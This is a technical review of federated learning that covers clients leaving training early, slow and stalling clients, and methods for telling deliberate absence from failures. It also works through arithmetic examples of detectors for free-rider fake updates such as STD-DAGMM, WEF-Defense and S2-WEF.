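In an experiment on CIFAR-10, with very different data on each client, average accuracy peaked at about 46% before anyone left and had fallen to about 22% after 500 steps. When clients were easier to satisfy, more of them left, and accuracy nearly always fell for both the best-served and worst-served clients. The gap between clients widened as their data became more different. The final model drifts towards the clients that remain, so the worst-served may well be those that left early, or groups that only those clients represented.

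These figures overstate the loss in one respect, because Han and colleagues assume that the server can't store earlier models. A real server could go back to the one that scored 46%. A client that leaves keeps the satisfactory model it left with, so a bad final model hurts it only if it needs later versions. Most of the harm falls on the clients still training, which have to do more rounds, and on future users whose data resemble those of the clients that left.

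Han and colleagues propose an algorithm, ADA-GD, that keeps clients from leaving by not fully satisfying any of them until all are nearly satisfied. In each round, the clients send their current losses and gradients, and the server predicts which clients the next step might satisfy. If there are none, it takes an ordinary step. If there are some, it averages the other clients' gradients and removes any part that would change the losses of the clients close to being satisfied. Once all clients are close, the server stops training and distributes the model.

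In the example, suppose the server acts when a client's loss falls to 0.2. Client 2 reaches that point at x = 1.2, y = 1. The server then lowers x and y together, which keeps x − y at 0.2 while client 1's loss falls. Training ends at x = 0.4, y = 0.2, with both losses at 0.2 and both clients still taking part. Han and colleagues prove that ADA-GD keeps every client to the end, with an average loss at most slightly above the threshold. In a test with two clients, one left ordinary federated averaging around step 130 and the model got worse, while under ADA-GD both stayed and the model kept improving.

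The proof assumes that the clients' losses are convex, that a single model suits every client perfectly, and that the clients' gradients never align. Each client takes only one exact gradient step per round, and the proof doesn't estimate how long training takes. The server also needs each client's threshold and a truthful report of its loss, and it must see each gradient separately, which secure aggregation prevents. The analysis also ignores the possibility that a client able to train on its own could take a nearly satisfactory model and finish training it locally.

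Han and colleagues consider a setting between phones and small consortia, such as a government agency that recruits a few dozen hospitals for a national study. They say defection is not a problem in ordinary cross-silo training. Their argument doesn't obviously support this, since a bank in a consortium of ten can be satisfied early too. But contracts like those Kuo and colleagues heard about would make leaving more expensive.

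### Waiting for the slowest client

In ordinary federated averaging, a round lasts as long as its slowest client takes. If ten clients need 60 seconds each and an eleventh needs 300, the round takes 300 seconds and the ten fast clients sit idle for 240 of them. The server completes 12 rounds an hour, compared with 60 without the slow client.

Real systems show the same effect. In *CLIP* (2025), one client with a 33% slower processor lengthened rounds by 24.2%, and one with a slower phone connection lengthened them by 12.7%. In *Pisces* (2022), Jiang, Wang and colleagues found that their server spent between 33.2% and 57.2% of training time waiting for the slowest clients. The problem grows with the number of clients, because a large group is more likely to include a very slow one. At Meta, the average round with 1,000 phones took 21 times as long as the average phone needed to train.

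Servers have several ways to avoid the wait. In the example they work out as follows:

| Rule | Length of a round | Slow client's share of the updates |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for everyone | 300 seconds | 1 in 11 |
| Ignore updates after 90 seconds | 90 seconds | None |
| Use the first ten updates | 60 seconds | None |
| Asynchronous: no rounds, use each update as it arrives | – | 1 in 51 |

The simplest way to handle slow clients is to set a deadline. In *DisAgg* (2026), leaving out the slowest 10% of clients, those on old 3G connections, made training much faster but lowered accuracy by about 1.5% after 30 rounds. Another version limits only the time for local training, so slow clients return a partly trained update. *Learning from straggler clients in federated learning* (Hard, Girgis and colleagues, 2024) reports that this also sped up federated averaging, but the model learned less from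 slow clients when they held unusual data.

Over-selection means inviting more clients than the server needs, typically 30% more, and using the first updates to arrive. A server that needs 1,000 updates invites 1,300 clients and discards the last 300. Google's system does this, and it protects against dropouts as well as delays. Its weakness is that slow clients are not a random sample. Huba and colleagues found that the slowest phones often hold the most data, because they have more examples to work through. They trained a model to predict the next word on Meta's phones and measured its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is, where lower is better:

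| Method | All clients | Clients with the most data (99th percentile) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for everyone | 68.38 | 47.82 | 130.6 hours |
| Over-selection | 72.97 | 73.24 | 18.6 hours |
| Asynchronous | 57.32 | 38.51 | 18.3 hours |

Over-selection made training seven times faster, but perplexity rose by 53% for the clients with the most data.

Hard and colleagues tested what happens when slow clients hold data that nobody else has. They divided handwritten characters among 3,400 simulated clients so that only 800 had the digits 0 to 4, and made those 800 slower, with a median time of 151 seconds compared with 59 for the others. In set-ups of this kind, over-selection generally reduced accuracy, both overall and on the slow clients' classes. It did not have this effect when clients were slower only because they had more examples. Choosing fast clients in advance carries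 a similar risk. Jiang and colleagues tested Oort, a method that favours clients with informative data but penalises slow ones. When the slow clients held the better data, Oort took 2.7 times as long as random selection to reach the same accuracy.

Asynchronous training has no rounds. Each client starts from the current global model and returns its update when it has finished. *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (2021) describes the method Meta uses, in which the server collects updates in a buffer and changes the global model once the buffer holds a set number. Clients don't wait for each other, but a slow client's update is stale because it is based on an old version of the model. In the example, the ten fast clients return 50 updates while the slow one works on its first, so if the server applies each update as it arrives, the slow client's update is 50 versions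 out of date.

The slow client also loses influence because its share of the updates falls from 1 in 11 to 1 in 51. Chang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning*, call this "heterogeneity amplification" because it biases the model towards the fast clients' data. Their remedy is for the server to store the latest update from every client and average all of them whenever a new one arrives. Each client then has equal weight, but some of the stored updates are old. A second version limits the effect of clients with extreme delays. Without this limit, a client could send one update, stop training and still count in every later average.

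Huba and colleagues, by contrast, found no sampling bias in Meta's asynchronous training, probably because the population is so large. Meta draws on about 100 million phones and gives each free place to a new one, so slow phones supply updates in proportion to how often the server picks them. In a small consortium, fast members start again as soon as they finish, so they supply more updates. Equal sampling may still not be enough, because in Hard and colleagues' simulations Meta's method trained quickly but did poorly on classes that only slow clients held.

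Hard and colleagues propose two ways to use late updates, both of which depend on slow clients eventually reporting. In the first, the server adds late updates to its record of the round they belong to and uses these records to build "teacher" models, which later clients learn to imitate while they train on their own data. In the second, the server keeps another model, a running average that includes the late updates. On posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, the two methods reached 25.0% and 25.2% accuracy on the slow clients' topics, against a best of 25.6%, in less than a tenth of the time.

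### Slowing down on purpose

This evidence covers slow processors, weak connections and large datasets, and almost none of it concerns deliberate delay. *FedLesScan* (2022) tests systems in which up to 70% of clients are late or crash, and states that it studies their behaviour "rather than the clients' intentions". Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues mention healthcare as a field where malicious clients hold up updates, but describe no particular incident. They note that a client can pause or throttle its processor with only small changes to its training script.

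The effect of deliberate delay is still partly predictable, because it lengthens a round just as much as an accidental delay of the same duration. If the server waits for every client, a single client can hold up training indefinitely. If the server sets a 90-second deadline and the other clients need 60 seconds, one client can report after 89 seconds every time, making each round 48% longer without breaking any rule. If the server invites 13 clients and uses the first ten updates, four clients have to stall together to delay a round. In asynchronous training, a client that stalls mostly reduces its own influence.

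Over-selection makes it easy for an unwilling client to avoid contributing. The client can download the model and train slowly or not at all, and the server drops it from the round as it would any slow phone. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues suggest giving less weight to clients that are repeatedly late or absent, or removing them. This would also push out honest clients with old hardware, and in Hard and colleagues' simulations some of the data existed only on those clients.

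## Can a server tell an unwilling client from a failed connection?

In a single round, the server can't tell whether an update is missing because a phone's battery went flat, a hospital's network failed, or a bank decided to save on computing.

For some purposes, a server doesn't need to know whether a client is unwilling or has lost its connection. *Flamingo* (2023), a secure aggregation protocol, only has to work despite a certain number of dropouts. Its analysis sets a limit on honest dropouts and counts malicious ones on top of that. Correcting the bias that absences cause doesn't require knowing each client's motive either. *FLOSS* (Goetze, Felten and colleagues, 2025) records one yes-or-no value per user, which is "no" if the device is too slow or the user has opted out of sharing. The server estimates how likely each kind of user is to respond and favours those who rarely do. If rural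 users respond a quarter of the time and urban users half of the time, a rural user who responds is twice as likely to be selected as an urban user who responds. In simulations of a simple two-class task, accuracy came close to that of training without absences as the number of clients grew.

Any such correction needs assumptions when absence depends on data the server can't see. Goetze and colleagues assume that a user's data affect willingness only through satisfaction with the app, which the app can ask about. They also need a known property of the device that is related to satisfaction but doesn't otherwise affect absence. They suggest processing power, a doubtful choice because slow processors also make clients late.

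The cause matters once the server wants to penalise a client, because it may then punish someone for a bad connection.

### Counting absences

In their survey, Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues recommend tracking dropouts over time to see whether certain clients disappear at crucial stages, but they report no experiment that did this. The simplest way to do it is to count each client's missed rounds and flag any client that misses too many.

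At Google, Bonawitz and colleagues found that between 6% and 10% of phones dropped out of a round on average, because of computing errors, network failures or a change in the phone's state, such as its owner picking it up. Suppose that every honest client misses each round with a probability of 10%, independently of the other rounds. Over 30 rounds it misses three on average, and the probability that it misses exactly k is

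C(30, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9³⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k rounds out of 30. Adding this up for k = 9 to 30 gives 0.002. If the server flags every client that misses nine or more rounds, it will wrongly accuse about two in every 1,000 honest clients.

An unwilling client that knows the rule can miss eight rounds, more than a quarter of the total, without the server noticing. Wireless networks have the same problem with nodes that deliberately discard messages. *Packet Drop Attack Detection Techniques in Wireless Ad hoc Networks* (2014) describes nodes that learn the threshold and stay just below it.

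The false positive rate also depends heavily on the assumption that honest clients are alike and that their absences are independent. The average dropout rate is 10% in every row of this table:

| Honest clients | Wrongly flagged per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| All miss 10% of rounds, independently | 2 |
| 800 miss 5% and 200 miss 30%, independently | 114 |
| All miss 10%, in outages that last three rounds | 70 |

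The rule flags a client that misses at least nine of the 30 rounds. A client with a 30% dropout rate misses nine rounds on average, so the rule flags it 57% of the time if its dropouts are independent. If outages instead remove whole blocks of three rounds, a client with a 10% dropout rate is flagged when it loses at least three of the ten blocks, which happens 7% of the time.

If ten unwilling clients that each miss 30% of rounds are added, the rule flags about six of them. When all honest clients have the same 10% rate, the rule flags about eight clients in total, so most of them are unwilling. With the unequal rates, it flags about 120, and 95% of them are honest.

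Real clients differ widely in how often they are available. *Robust Synchronisation for Federated Learning in The Face of Correlated Device Failure* (Behfar and Mortier, 2026) examined records of 1,000 devices, counting a device as available when it was charging and on wi-fi. Of the 1,000 devices, 213 were available less than 5% of the time, and over 60% were available less than half of the time. A phone with short periods of availability is more likely to be interrupted during a round, though being available isn't the same as staying to the end. In *Resource-Efficient Federated Learning* (2021), which used a week of records from 136,000 phone users, up to 70% of clients were available for less than ten minutes at a time. Bonawitz and colleagues add that most people in some countries rarely have an unmetered connection, so a uniform threshold could systematically penalise clients in those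 countries.

The server could instead compare each client with its own past behavior. This would help with a client that trains reliably at first and later starts to skip, but not with one that skips from the beginning, because its baseline would already be high. The comparison also needs a long history, and a phone will probably take part only once in a training run. Google's system has phones take part anonymously and checks only that the device and app are genuine.

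A consortium can keep such histories, but it has to repeat the test. If ten honest organisations train for 300 rounds and the server checks each one every 30 rounds, it makes 100 checks. Even if each organisation drops out independently at the same 10% rate, the server has an 18% chance of falsely accusing at least one of them.

The server also has to decide what counts as an absence. In an appendix, Bonawitz and colleagues break down almost 1.5 million training sessions on phones. The phone completed the round in 75% of sessions. In 22%, it finished training but the server rejected its update because the reporting window had closed. Another 2% were interrupted. If the server counted every session without an accepted update as an absence, most of those absences would come from phones that had finished training.

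### Clues to the cause

The timing of absences can be more informative than their number. Suppose that five of the 30 rounds need much more computation because they require more passes over the data, and that a client misses three rounds, all among those five. Three misses are only average, but if they were random, the chance of all three falling on the demanding rounds would be about 1 in 400. The server has to choose the five rounds before looking at the absences, because it will always find some pattern if it looks for one afterwards. An honest client with weak hardware could show the same pattern, since it is most likely to fail in the demanding rounds. An unwilling client could avoid the pattern by skipping rounds at random, though it would save less computation.

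Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues are more concerned about clients that withdraw at critical stages to disrupt training. In tests by Stricker and colleagues, absences mattered most in the last two rounds. Missing those rounds would suit a saboteur better than a free-rider, who wants a good final model. But an organisation can also lose its connection then by chance.

A dead connection stops traffic both ways, so a client that fetches every new global model but rarely returns an update is also suspicious. There can be an innocent reason, though. *Keep It Simple* describes a weed-detecting farm robot that, when low on power, may keep receiving data but stop sending to save energy for navigation. An unwilling client that only wants the finished model can avoid suspicion by skipping the intermediate downloads too, which makes it look like any other offline client.

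*Keep It Simple* also simulated upload and download failures separately, with three farm sites as clients. In each test, one site randomly failed to upload its model or to download the new global one, and succeeded in 25% to 100% of rounds. Upload failures reduced accuracy by less than 4% after 2,000 rounds. Download failures did more damage at every site, probably because a client that misses the new model keeps training an old one. The failures were all random, so the experiment didn't test whether a server could identify their cause.

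If several clients on the same network disappear together, a shared fault is the likely explanation. Behfar and Mortier list shared wi-fi, shared power supplies and common sleeping hours as causes, and *Federated Learning under Heterogeneous and Correlated Client Availability* (2023) notes that clients in the same time zone tend to be available at similar times. Behfar and Mortier's system uses past absences and network measurements to estimate which devices fail together, so it can choose a more varied set of devices. It also distinguishes temporary from chronic failures, but only in terms of whether a device is likely to come back, so a client that has left for good because it has the model it wanted would look like a chronic failure.

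A server could use the same information to look for clients that vanish while their neighbours stay connected. A network fault is then less likely, but the client may still have crashed. Stricker and colleagues mention misconfiguration and software bugs as reasons for an organisation to drop out, and either can affect one organisation alone. An unwilling client can also stay offline after a real outage ends, and several clients with the same owner can imitate an outage by disconnecting together. In a consortium of hospitals in different cities, there may be no neighbours to compare.

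When an update is late, the server can check whether the delay fits the hardware the client declared. *CLIP* shows that a slow processor lengthens local training, while a slow connection lengthens both the download and the upload. A client that blames its connection should therefore also be slow to receive the model. *CLIP* also found that training a smaller version of the model can remove the delay from a slow processor but not from a slow connection. *CLIP* used smaller models to speed up training, but a server could also use them to test a client's explanation. If a client blames its processor but takes just as long with a much smaller model, its explanation is doubtful.

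Honest clients can fail these tests too, because other jobs on the same machine may slow them down unpredictably. *FedLesScan* studies clients that run on rented cloud services, where speed depends on the machine the provider assigns. The customer often doesn't know that machine's processor type, so even an honest declaration of hardware may be wrong. A client that plans to stall can declare slow hardware from the start, or shorten its delay when it receives a smaller model. But declaring slow hardware may lose it a place in the training, which is why other clients claim faster hardware than they have.

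A server that pays clients could also offer more for randomly chosen rounds. If a client attends those rounds more often, at least some of its absences were probably voluntary, because higher pay doesn't fix a failed connection. The rounds must be chosen at random, or they might coincide with times when the client's connection is good anyway.

However, a client that chooses to be absent isn't always breaking an agreement. Goetze and colleagues describe users whose privacy agreement lets them opt out at any time, perhaps because their data are sensitive. An honest hospital might also reserve a machine for training only when the payment covers the cost. An unwilling client can hide that it responds to payment by skipping the better-paid rounds too, or it can join those rounds and send fake updates. In the second case, the server has to detect a fake update instead of explaining a missing one.

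### What researchers have tested

No published federated learning experiment appears to have mixed clients that skip rounds on purpose with clients that fail by accident and measured how often the server could tell them apart. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues describe treating slow clients fairly when malicious stragglers are also present as an open design challenge. *FedLesScan* lowers the priority of any client that misses a round, whatever the reason, and clears the missed round from the client's record if it finishes late.

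The closest attempt concerns the quality of updates, not their absence. Gupta, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need*, present MUD-HoG, a method for distinguishing malicious clients from "unreliable" ones, by which they mean honest clients with poor data. The server keeps two records for each client: the average of its last three updates (the short history) and the sum of all its updates (the long history). It then sorts clients in four steps:

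1. It flags clients whose short history points more than 90 degrees away from the median client's. These are probably reversing their updates to damage the model.
2. It groups the remaining short histories into clusters. In the smaller cluster, it looks for the largest gap in distance from the median and treats the clients beyond that gap as attackers who add noise.
3. It splits the long histories of the remaining clients into two groups, and treats the smaller group as attackers who train on mislabelled data.
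4. Among the clients still left, it labels as unreliable those whose short history points in a clearly different direction from the median. It keeps their updates but halves their weight.

Gupta and colleagues tested this with 40 clients over 40 rounds, on images of handwritten digits and of clothing. For the set-ups with 11 malicious and three unreliable clients, they reported the share of rounds in which the server correctly flagged such clients. This detection ratio was 87.7% to 90% for malicious clients and 85% to 87.5% for unreliable ones. It could not exceed 90% because the server waited for enough history and for two matching verdicts in a row. The server first identified the unreliable clients in round 5 or 6, and the ratios imply that it flagged them in every round after that.

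These results are good, but the detection ratio counts only correct flags, so it doesn't show how many ordinary clients the server wrongly flagged. Gupta and colleagues also assume that malicious clients attack in every round, which excludes clients that misbehave only in some rounds.

The test also provides little evidence about whether a client is willing. To simulate unreliable clients, Gupta and colleagues blurred half of those clients' images and had them train on a random 30% of their data, as a slow device might. A client with fast hardware that used only 30% of its data to save money could send much the same update and receive the same label. MUD-HoG separates harmful updates from weak ones, but an unwilling client may send a weak update, and a client that sends nothing gives the method no new evidence.

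Research on computer networks has addressed intent more directly, because routers and wireless nodes can lose messages by accident or discard them on purpose. Marzullo and co-authors, writing about compromised routers, call it "fundamentally unsound" to infer malice from a fixed number of losses, because ordinary congestion also causes them. Setting that number too low flags honest routers, while setting it too high misses attacks on a single victim. Shu and Krunz, in *Privacy-preserving and truthful detection of packet dropping attacks*, use the whole sequence of losses to judge whether link errors alone could explain it or only link errors combined with deliberate dropping.

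*A Distributed Protocol for Detection of Packet Dropping Attack* (2011) starts from the innocent causes. Each node estimates the probabilities of congestion, collisions between transmissions, and timeouts, and attributes the remainder to malice:

P(malicious) = 1 − (P(congestion) + P(collision) + P(timeout))

If the three innocent causes account for 85% of a node's losses, the formula attributes the other 15% to malice, including any losses from an unlisted cause such as a software bug. A federated server could apply the same method to crashes, lost connections and interrupted sessions, but it would have less evidence. A wireless node can overhear whether its neighbour passes a message on, whereas a server usually learns about a client's crash or interruption only from the client's own software, which an unwilling client may be able to alter.

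## What in an update shows that no training took place?

A fake update has the right length and arrives on time, so the server has to check its values for evidence of training. Real training changes some parameters a lot and others hardly at all, in a pattern that depends on the client's data. Detection methods either compare the updates from one round with each other or require a record from each client of how its parameters changed during training. Both need each client's submission separately, so neither works under secure aggregation.

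### Comparing the updates of one round

Lin and colleagues ran the first tests in 2019. They divided the MNIST handwritten digits among 100 clients, one of them a free-rider, and trained a network with nearly 200,000 parameters. The server examined the updates from round 5, early in training, and separately those from round 80, when the model had almost converged.

One study first tried an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. Because the code can't hold everything, the network learns what most inputs have in common, and it should rebuild unusual inputs with larger errors. The free-rider sent random numbers between −0.0001 and 0.0001, but its error was the smallest of all 100 clients.

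Lin and colleagues suspect that the fake was too small. Numbers drawn uniformly from that range have a standard deviation of about 0.00006. A range ten times as wide matched the honest clients' updates later in training, so those updates had a standard deviation of about 0.0006. An autoencoder that returned zero for every parameter would make an error ten times smaller on the fake than on an honest update. *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* describes the broader problem that an autoencoder sometimes generalises so well that it also rebuilds anomalies accurately and therefore misses them.

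The next method they tried was DAGMM, short for "deep autoencoding Gaussian mixture model", which scores an update in three steps:

1. An autoencoder compresses the update into a short code and rebuilds it.
2. The method appends two numbers to the code, the distance between the original and the rebuilt update and the angle between them. Call the resulting short vector z.
3. A second network describes how the z vectors of all clients are distributed, as a sum of bell-shaped clouds, and gives each client an energy:

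E(z) = −log(φ₁·N₁(z) + φ₂·N₂(z) + …)

Here N₁, N₂ and so on are the clouds (Gaussian distributions), and φ₁, φ₂ and so on are their weights, which add up to 1. A client far from all the clouds gets a high energy, and the server treats it as suspicious. *Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* introduced this method, DAGMM, which trains the compression and the density estimate together. The paper criticises earlier approaches for training them separately, because the compression may then discard information that the estimate needs.

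DAGMM gave the free-rider that sent random numbers the highest energy, even when the numbers had the same spread as honest updates and most clients held only one digit. Lin and colleagues think the angle helped, since random numbers point in a different direction from honest updates.

### Why the server's learning rate matters

A free-rider that replays the previous round sends the last average update multiplied by s, the server's learning rate. DAGMM detected the replay when s was 1, but missed it early in training when s was about 0.3 or below. The small s shrank the fake update towards zero, making it easy to reconstruct, and the angle no longer helped detection because a replay points the same way as the honest updates.

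The shrinking that hid the fake from DAGMM also gave it a much smaller standard deviation than the honest updates. But a server can't rely on standard deviation alone, because with s = 1 the replay's standard deviation mostly overlapped with the honest clients' before round 10. Lin and colleagues therefore added the standard deviation to the vector z and called the result STD-DAGMM. It separated the free-rider from the other 99 clients at learning rates of 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, and it also caught the random-number fakes.

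STD-DAGMM gave the free-rider the highest energy even when the free-rider added noise to the replay. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.001, which made the fake's overall spread similar to an honest update's, and DAGMM's energy for the free-rider fell among those of the honest clients. STD-DAGMM's result is surprising because the free-rider had chosen the noise to hide the spread, which is the quantity that STD-DAGMM adds to DAGMM. Lin and colleagues don't explain the result.

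When 20 of the 100 clients were free-riders sending noisy replays, no threshold separated them from the honest clients. STD-DAGMM ranked them better than DAGMM did, but both methods got worse as the share of free-riders grew. When the 20 free-riders joined rounds irregularly and sent replays without noise, both methods caught all of them because the fake updates were too large.

These tests assume that the server keeps no history of clients' updates, so it evaluates each round separately. They also assume that free-riders don't collude. If they did, several could agree on updates that form their own cluster, which the mixture model might learn as normal.

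A later test by Nakamura was much less favourable to STD-DAGMM. With ten clients, one of them a free-rider, average F1-scores ranged from below 0.1 on the income data in Adult to 0.98 on the photos in CIFAR-100. The F1-score is 2·TP/(2·TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of free-riders correctly flagged, FP the number of honest clients wrongly flagged and FN the number of free-riders missed. Besides the number of clients, the two tests differed in how the detector was trained. Lin and colleagues fitted it to the same updates it was classifying, whereas Nakamura trained it beforehand on honest updates and then redistributed the data among the clients, so the updates it had to classify differed from those it was trained on. Nakamura suggests that this partly explains the poor scores. A consortium whose data change over time would have the same problem.

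### Counting which weights change

A free-rider can copy the result of training more easily than the steps that lead to it. *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces a detector based on this, called WEF-Defense after "weight evolving frequency". A client's data strongly activate some neurons and barely affect others, so some weights keep changing a lot while others stay nearly still. A free-rider without data doesn't know which weights would change a lot.

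Each client keeps a table of counts for one layer of the network, the second to last, with one count per weight. All counts start at zero. After each local step, the client does the following:

1. It works out how much each weight in the layer changed, ignoring the sign.
2. It averages these changes over the layer.
3. It adds 1 to the count of every weight that changed by more than the average.

The result is the WEF matrix, which the client sends with its update. Here is an honest client with a layer of four weights, in two rows of two, and three local steps:

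| Step | Size of each change (top row; bottom row) | Average | Counts so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, 0.1; 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3 | 1, 0; 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.1; 0.5, 0.1 | 0.3 | 2, 0; 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0.4, 0.3; 0.0, 0.1 | 0.2 | 3, 1; 1, 0 |

The client submits the matrix [3, 1; 1, 0]. The top-left weight changed by more than the average in every step, and the bottom-right weight did so in none.

A free-rider that replays the last round has only one set of weight changes to use. Suppose the global model's weights last changed by 0.6, 0.1; 0.4, 0.1, an average of 0.3. The two left-hand weights changed by more than the average, so the free-rider gives them the full count of 3 and the others 0, which makes its matrix 3, 0; 3, 0. A client that returns the global model unchanged has a matrix of zeros.

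Chen and colleagues state that the matrix contains no private information, but they don't test this. The method works because the matrix depends on the client's data, so the matrix probably reveals something about that data.

### The deviation score

The server compares the matrices with each other. For each client, it calculates the average distance to the other clients' matrices (Dis), the average cosine similarity to them (Cos, which is 1 when two matrices have the same proportions) and the average count in the client's own matrix (Avg). Chen and colleagues use three measures because distance alone fails when there are about as many free-riders as honest clients. The deviation score adds up how unusual the client is on each measure:

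Dev = |Dis − mean Dis| / S₁ + |Cos − mean Cos| / S₂ + |Avg − mean Avg| / S₃

The means are over all clients, and S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the sums of the same gaps over all clients. The server flags every client whose score is above the highest score minus 0.05. In this example, client 1 is the honest client from the last table and client 4 replays the previous round:

| Client | Matrix | Dis | Cos | Avg | Dev |
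|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 3, 1; 1, 0 | 1.55 | 0.916 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 2 (honest) | 3, 0; 1, 1 | 1.79 | 0.875 | 1.25 | 0.21 |
| 3 (honest) | 2, 1; 1, 0 | 1.73 | 0.904 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 4 (replay) | 3, 0; 3, 0 | 2.31 | 0.857 | 1.50 | 1.35 |

The threshold is 1.30, so the server flags only client 4.

Chen and colleagues tested WEF-Defense with ten clients on five datasets. They reported that it detected random numbers and noisy copies of the global model in the first round and replays in the third. Collecting and comparing the matrices made training take 23.8% longer on average. Honest clients with non-IID data were harder to separate from free-riders, because some of these honest clients had unusual matrices.

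The main measure of WEF-Defense's success was the accuracy of the model that free-riders ended up with. The server trained one model with the clients it flagged and another with the rest, so a successful defence leaves free-riders with a poor model. When digits were divided evenly among ten clients and one of them replayed updates, that client got a model with 98.05% accuracy without any defence and 9.52% with WEF-Defense, which is no better than guessing.

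The free-riders' low accuracy doesn't show whether the server flagged the right clients. Suppose nine of ten clients replay the same round and send identical matrices. The honest client is then alone on its side of the mean on all three measures, so it gets 0.5 on each and a total of 1.5, the highest possible score. The server flags the honest client, and the nine free-riders still get a poor model, because the server builds it only from their own updates. Chen and colleagues report that WEF-Defense works with up to 90% free-riders, but the free-riders would also get low accuracy if the server had swapped the labels.

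With this threshold, the server also flags at least one client in every round, even if all of them are honest, because the highest score is always above the highest score minus 0.05.

### Why adding up rounds hides a client that stops later

WEF-Defense adds each round's matrix to the previous ones. Chen and colleagues reason that the differences between honest clients and free-riders grow as the counts add up. This is true for a client that never trains, but if a client trains honestly at first, its early counts hide its later fake updates.

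Suppose client 4 trains honestly for a while and submits the same matrix as client 1, then switches to replays. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each kind of matrix stay the same from round to round. The cosine similarity between the two clients' accumulated matrices is then:

| Client 4's history | Similarity to client 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 fake round only | 0.85 |
| 2 honest rounds, then 1 fake | 0.98 |
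| 2 honest rounds, then 8 fake | 0.90 |
| 30 honest rounds, then 1 fake | 1.00 |

The similarity between the honest clients 1 and 2 is 0.91. If client 4 trains honestly for two rounds and then fakes eight, its similarity to client 1 is still nearly that high. After 30 honest rounds, the server has almost no chance of noticing when the client stops training.

Nakamura tested WEF-Defense with ten clients, three of which began to free-ride in the third round. On evenly divided MNIST digits, it got an F1-score of 0.31 against free-riders that return the global model with noise, and many free-riders of all kinds remained undetected until the last round. Using only the current round's matrix raised the score against noisy copies to 0.93, but the score against plain replays stayed at 0.20.

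Dropping the history didn't always help. With evenly divided CIFAR-100 photos, it lowered the score against free-riders sending random numbers from 0.99 to 0. Two honest rounds out of 100 do little to hide a free-rider, and adding up the matrices probably also averages out chance differences between honest clients.

### Simulating the fake

Replays are hard to detect by comparing clients because they come from the average of all clients, so they can look more typical than an update from an honest client with unusual data. But the server sent out the models that the free-rider uses to make its fake, so it can make the same fake itself. Nakamura's method, S2-WEF ("submitted and simulated weight evolving frequency"), uses this idea. It judges each round separately, in five steps.

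1. **Simulate.** The server subtracts the last two global models from each other. It gives every weight in the layer that changed by more than the average the full count e, the number of local steps, and gives the others 0. This is exactly the matrix of a free-rider that replays the last round without noise.
2. **Score the similarity.** For each client, the server divides the cosine similarity between the submitted and simulated matrices by the distance between them, plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. A client whose matrix is close to the simulated one gets a high score.
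3. **Score the deviation.** The server calculates the deviation score from this round's matrices only.
4. **Cluster.** Each client becomes a point with two coordinates, its similarity score and its deviation score. The server puts both on a common scale by subtracting the median and dividing by the median distance from the median. It then merges nearby points step by step until two groups remain. If the groups aren't clearly separate, it flags nobody. Otherwise it treats the group whose centre is farther from the median client as suspicious.
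5. **Vote.** A client fails the similarity test if its score is more than five median distances above the median. It fails the deviation test if its score is above the highest score minus 0.05·(10/N), where N is the number of clients. The server flags the whole suspicious group if at least half of its members fail the similarity test or at least half fail the deviation test, and leaves their updates out of that round's average.

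Both scores are necessary. Suppose, for example, that client 4 uses Nakamura's variant that forges the table of counts and gets the matrix 3, 1; 2, 0 instead of 3, 0; 3, 0.

| Client | Matrix | Similarity score | Deviation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 3, 1; 1, 0 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| 2 (honest) | 3, 0; 1, 1 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 3 (honest) | 2, 1; 1, 0 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 4 (forged) | 3, 1; 2, 0 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

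WEF-Defense, which uses only the deviation score, flags client 2, an honest client. The free-rider, client 4, has one of the least unusual deviation scores of the four. But its similarity score is far above the threshold of 0.45, and on the common scale client 4 lies about 20 units from the median client, while client 2 lies about five units away. The clustering puts client 4 in a group of its own, and it fails the similarity test, so the server flags it. The server doesn't flag client 2, which fails the deviation test but isn't in the suspicious group.

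A free-rider can avoid the similarity test by adding more noise, but the noise makes its matrix unlike the honest ones and raises its deviation score. When Nakamura ran each score alone, the deviation score caught every noisy copy of the global model but missed every forged table on Adult. The similarity score caught over 99% of the forged tables but no noisy copies.

### How well simulation worked

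The main experiment had ten clients and lasted 50 to 100 rounds. All the clients were honest for the first two rounds, and one free-rode from the third round on. Nakamura used four datasets (MNIST, Adult, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), divided both evenly and unevenly among the clients, and five kinds of fake update: random numbers, noisy copies of the global model, replays, noisy replays and forged tables. Nakamura ran each of the 40 combinations five times.

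S2-WEF reached an average F1-score of at least 0.90 in 39 of the 40 settings, and its lowest was 0.861. The comparison method was WEF-Defense without its history, which did equally well in many settings but failed in others:

| Setting (uneven data, one free-rider) | WEF-Defense without history | S2-WEF |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, replays | 0.000 | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-10, forged tables | 0.000 | 0.984 |
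| MNIST, replays | 0.184 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-100, replays | 0.989 | 0.989 |

A score of 0 means the server never flagged the free-rider. Since WEF-Defense always flags someone, it flagged at least one honest client in every round of those runs.

The high scores of WEF-Defense are also less impressive than they look. Suppose a method flags exactly one client per round. Over 50 rounds, it flags an honest client in the first two, when nobody is free-riding, and the free-rider in the other 48. Its F1-score is 2·48/(2·48 + 2) = 0.98, which is what WEF-Defense scored in several MNIST and Adult settings. Over 100 rounds, the F1-score would be 0.99, which is what WEF-Defense scored on evenly divided CIFAR-100. A method that always flags one client does well on a test with exactly one free-rider, and these figures barely reflect S2-WEF's ability to flag nobody.

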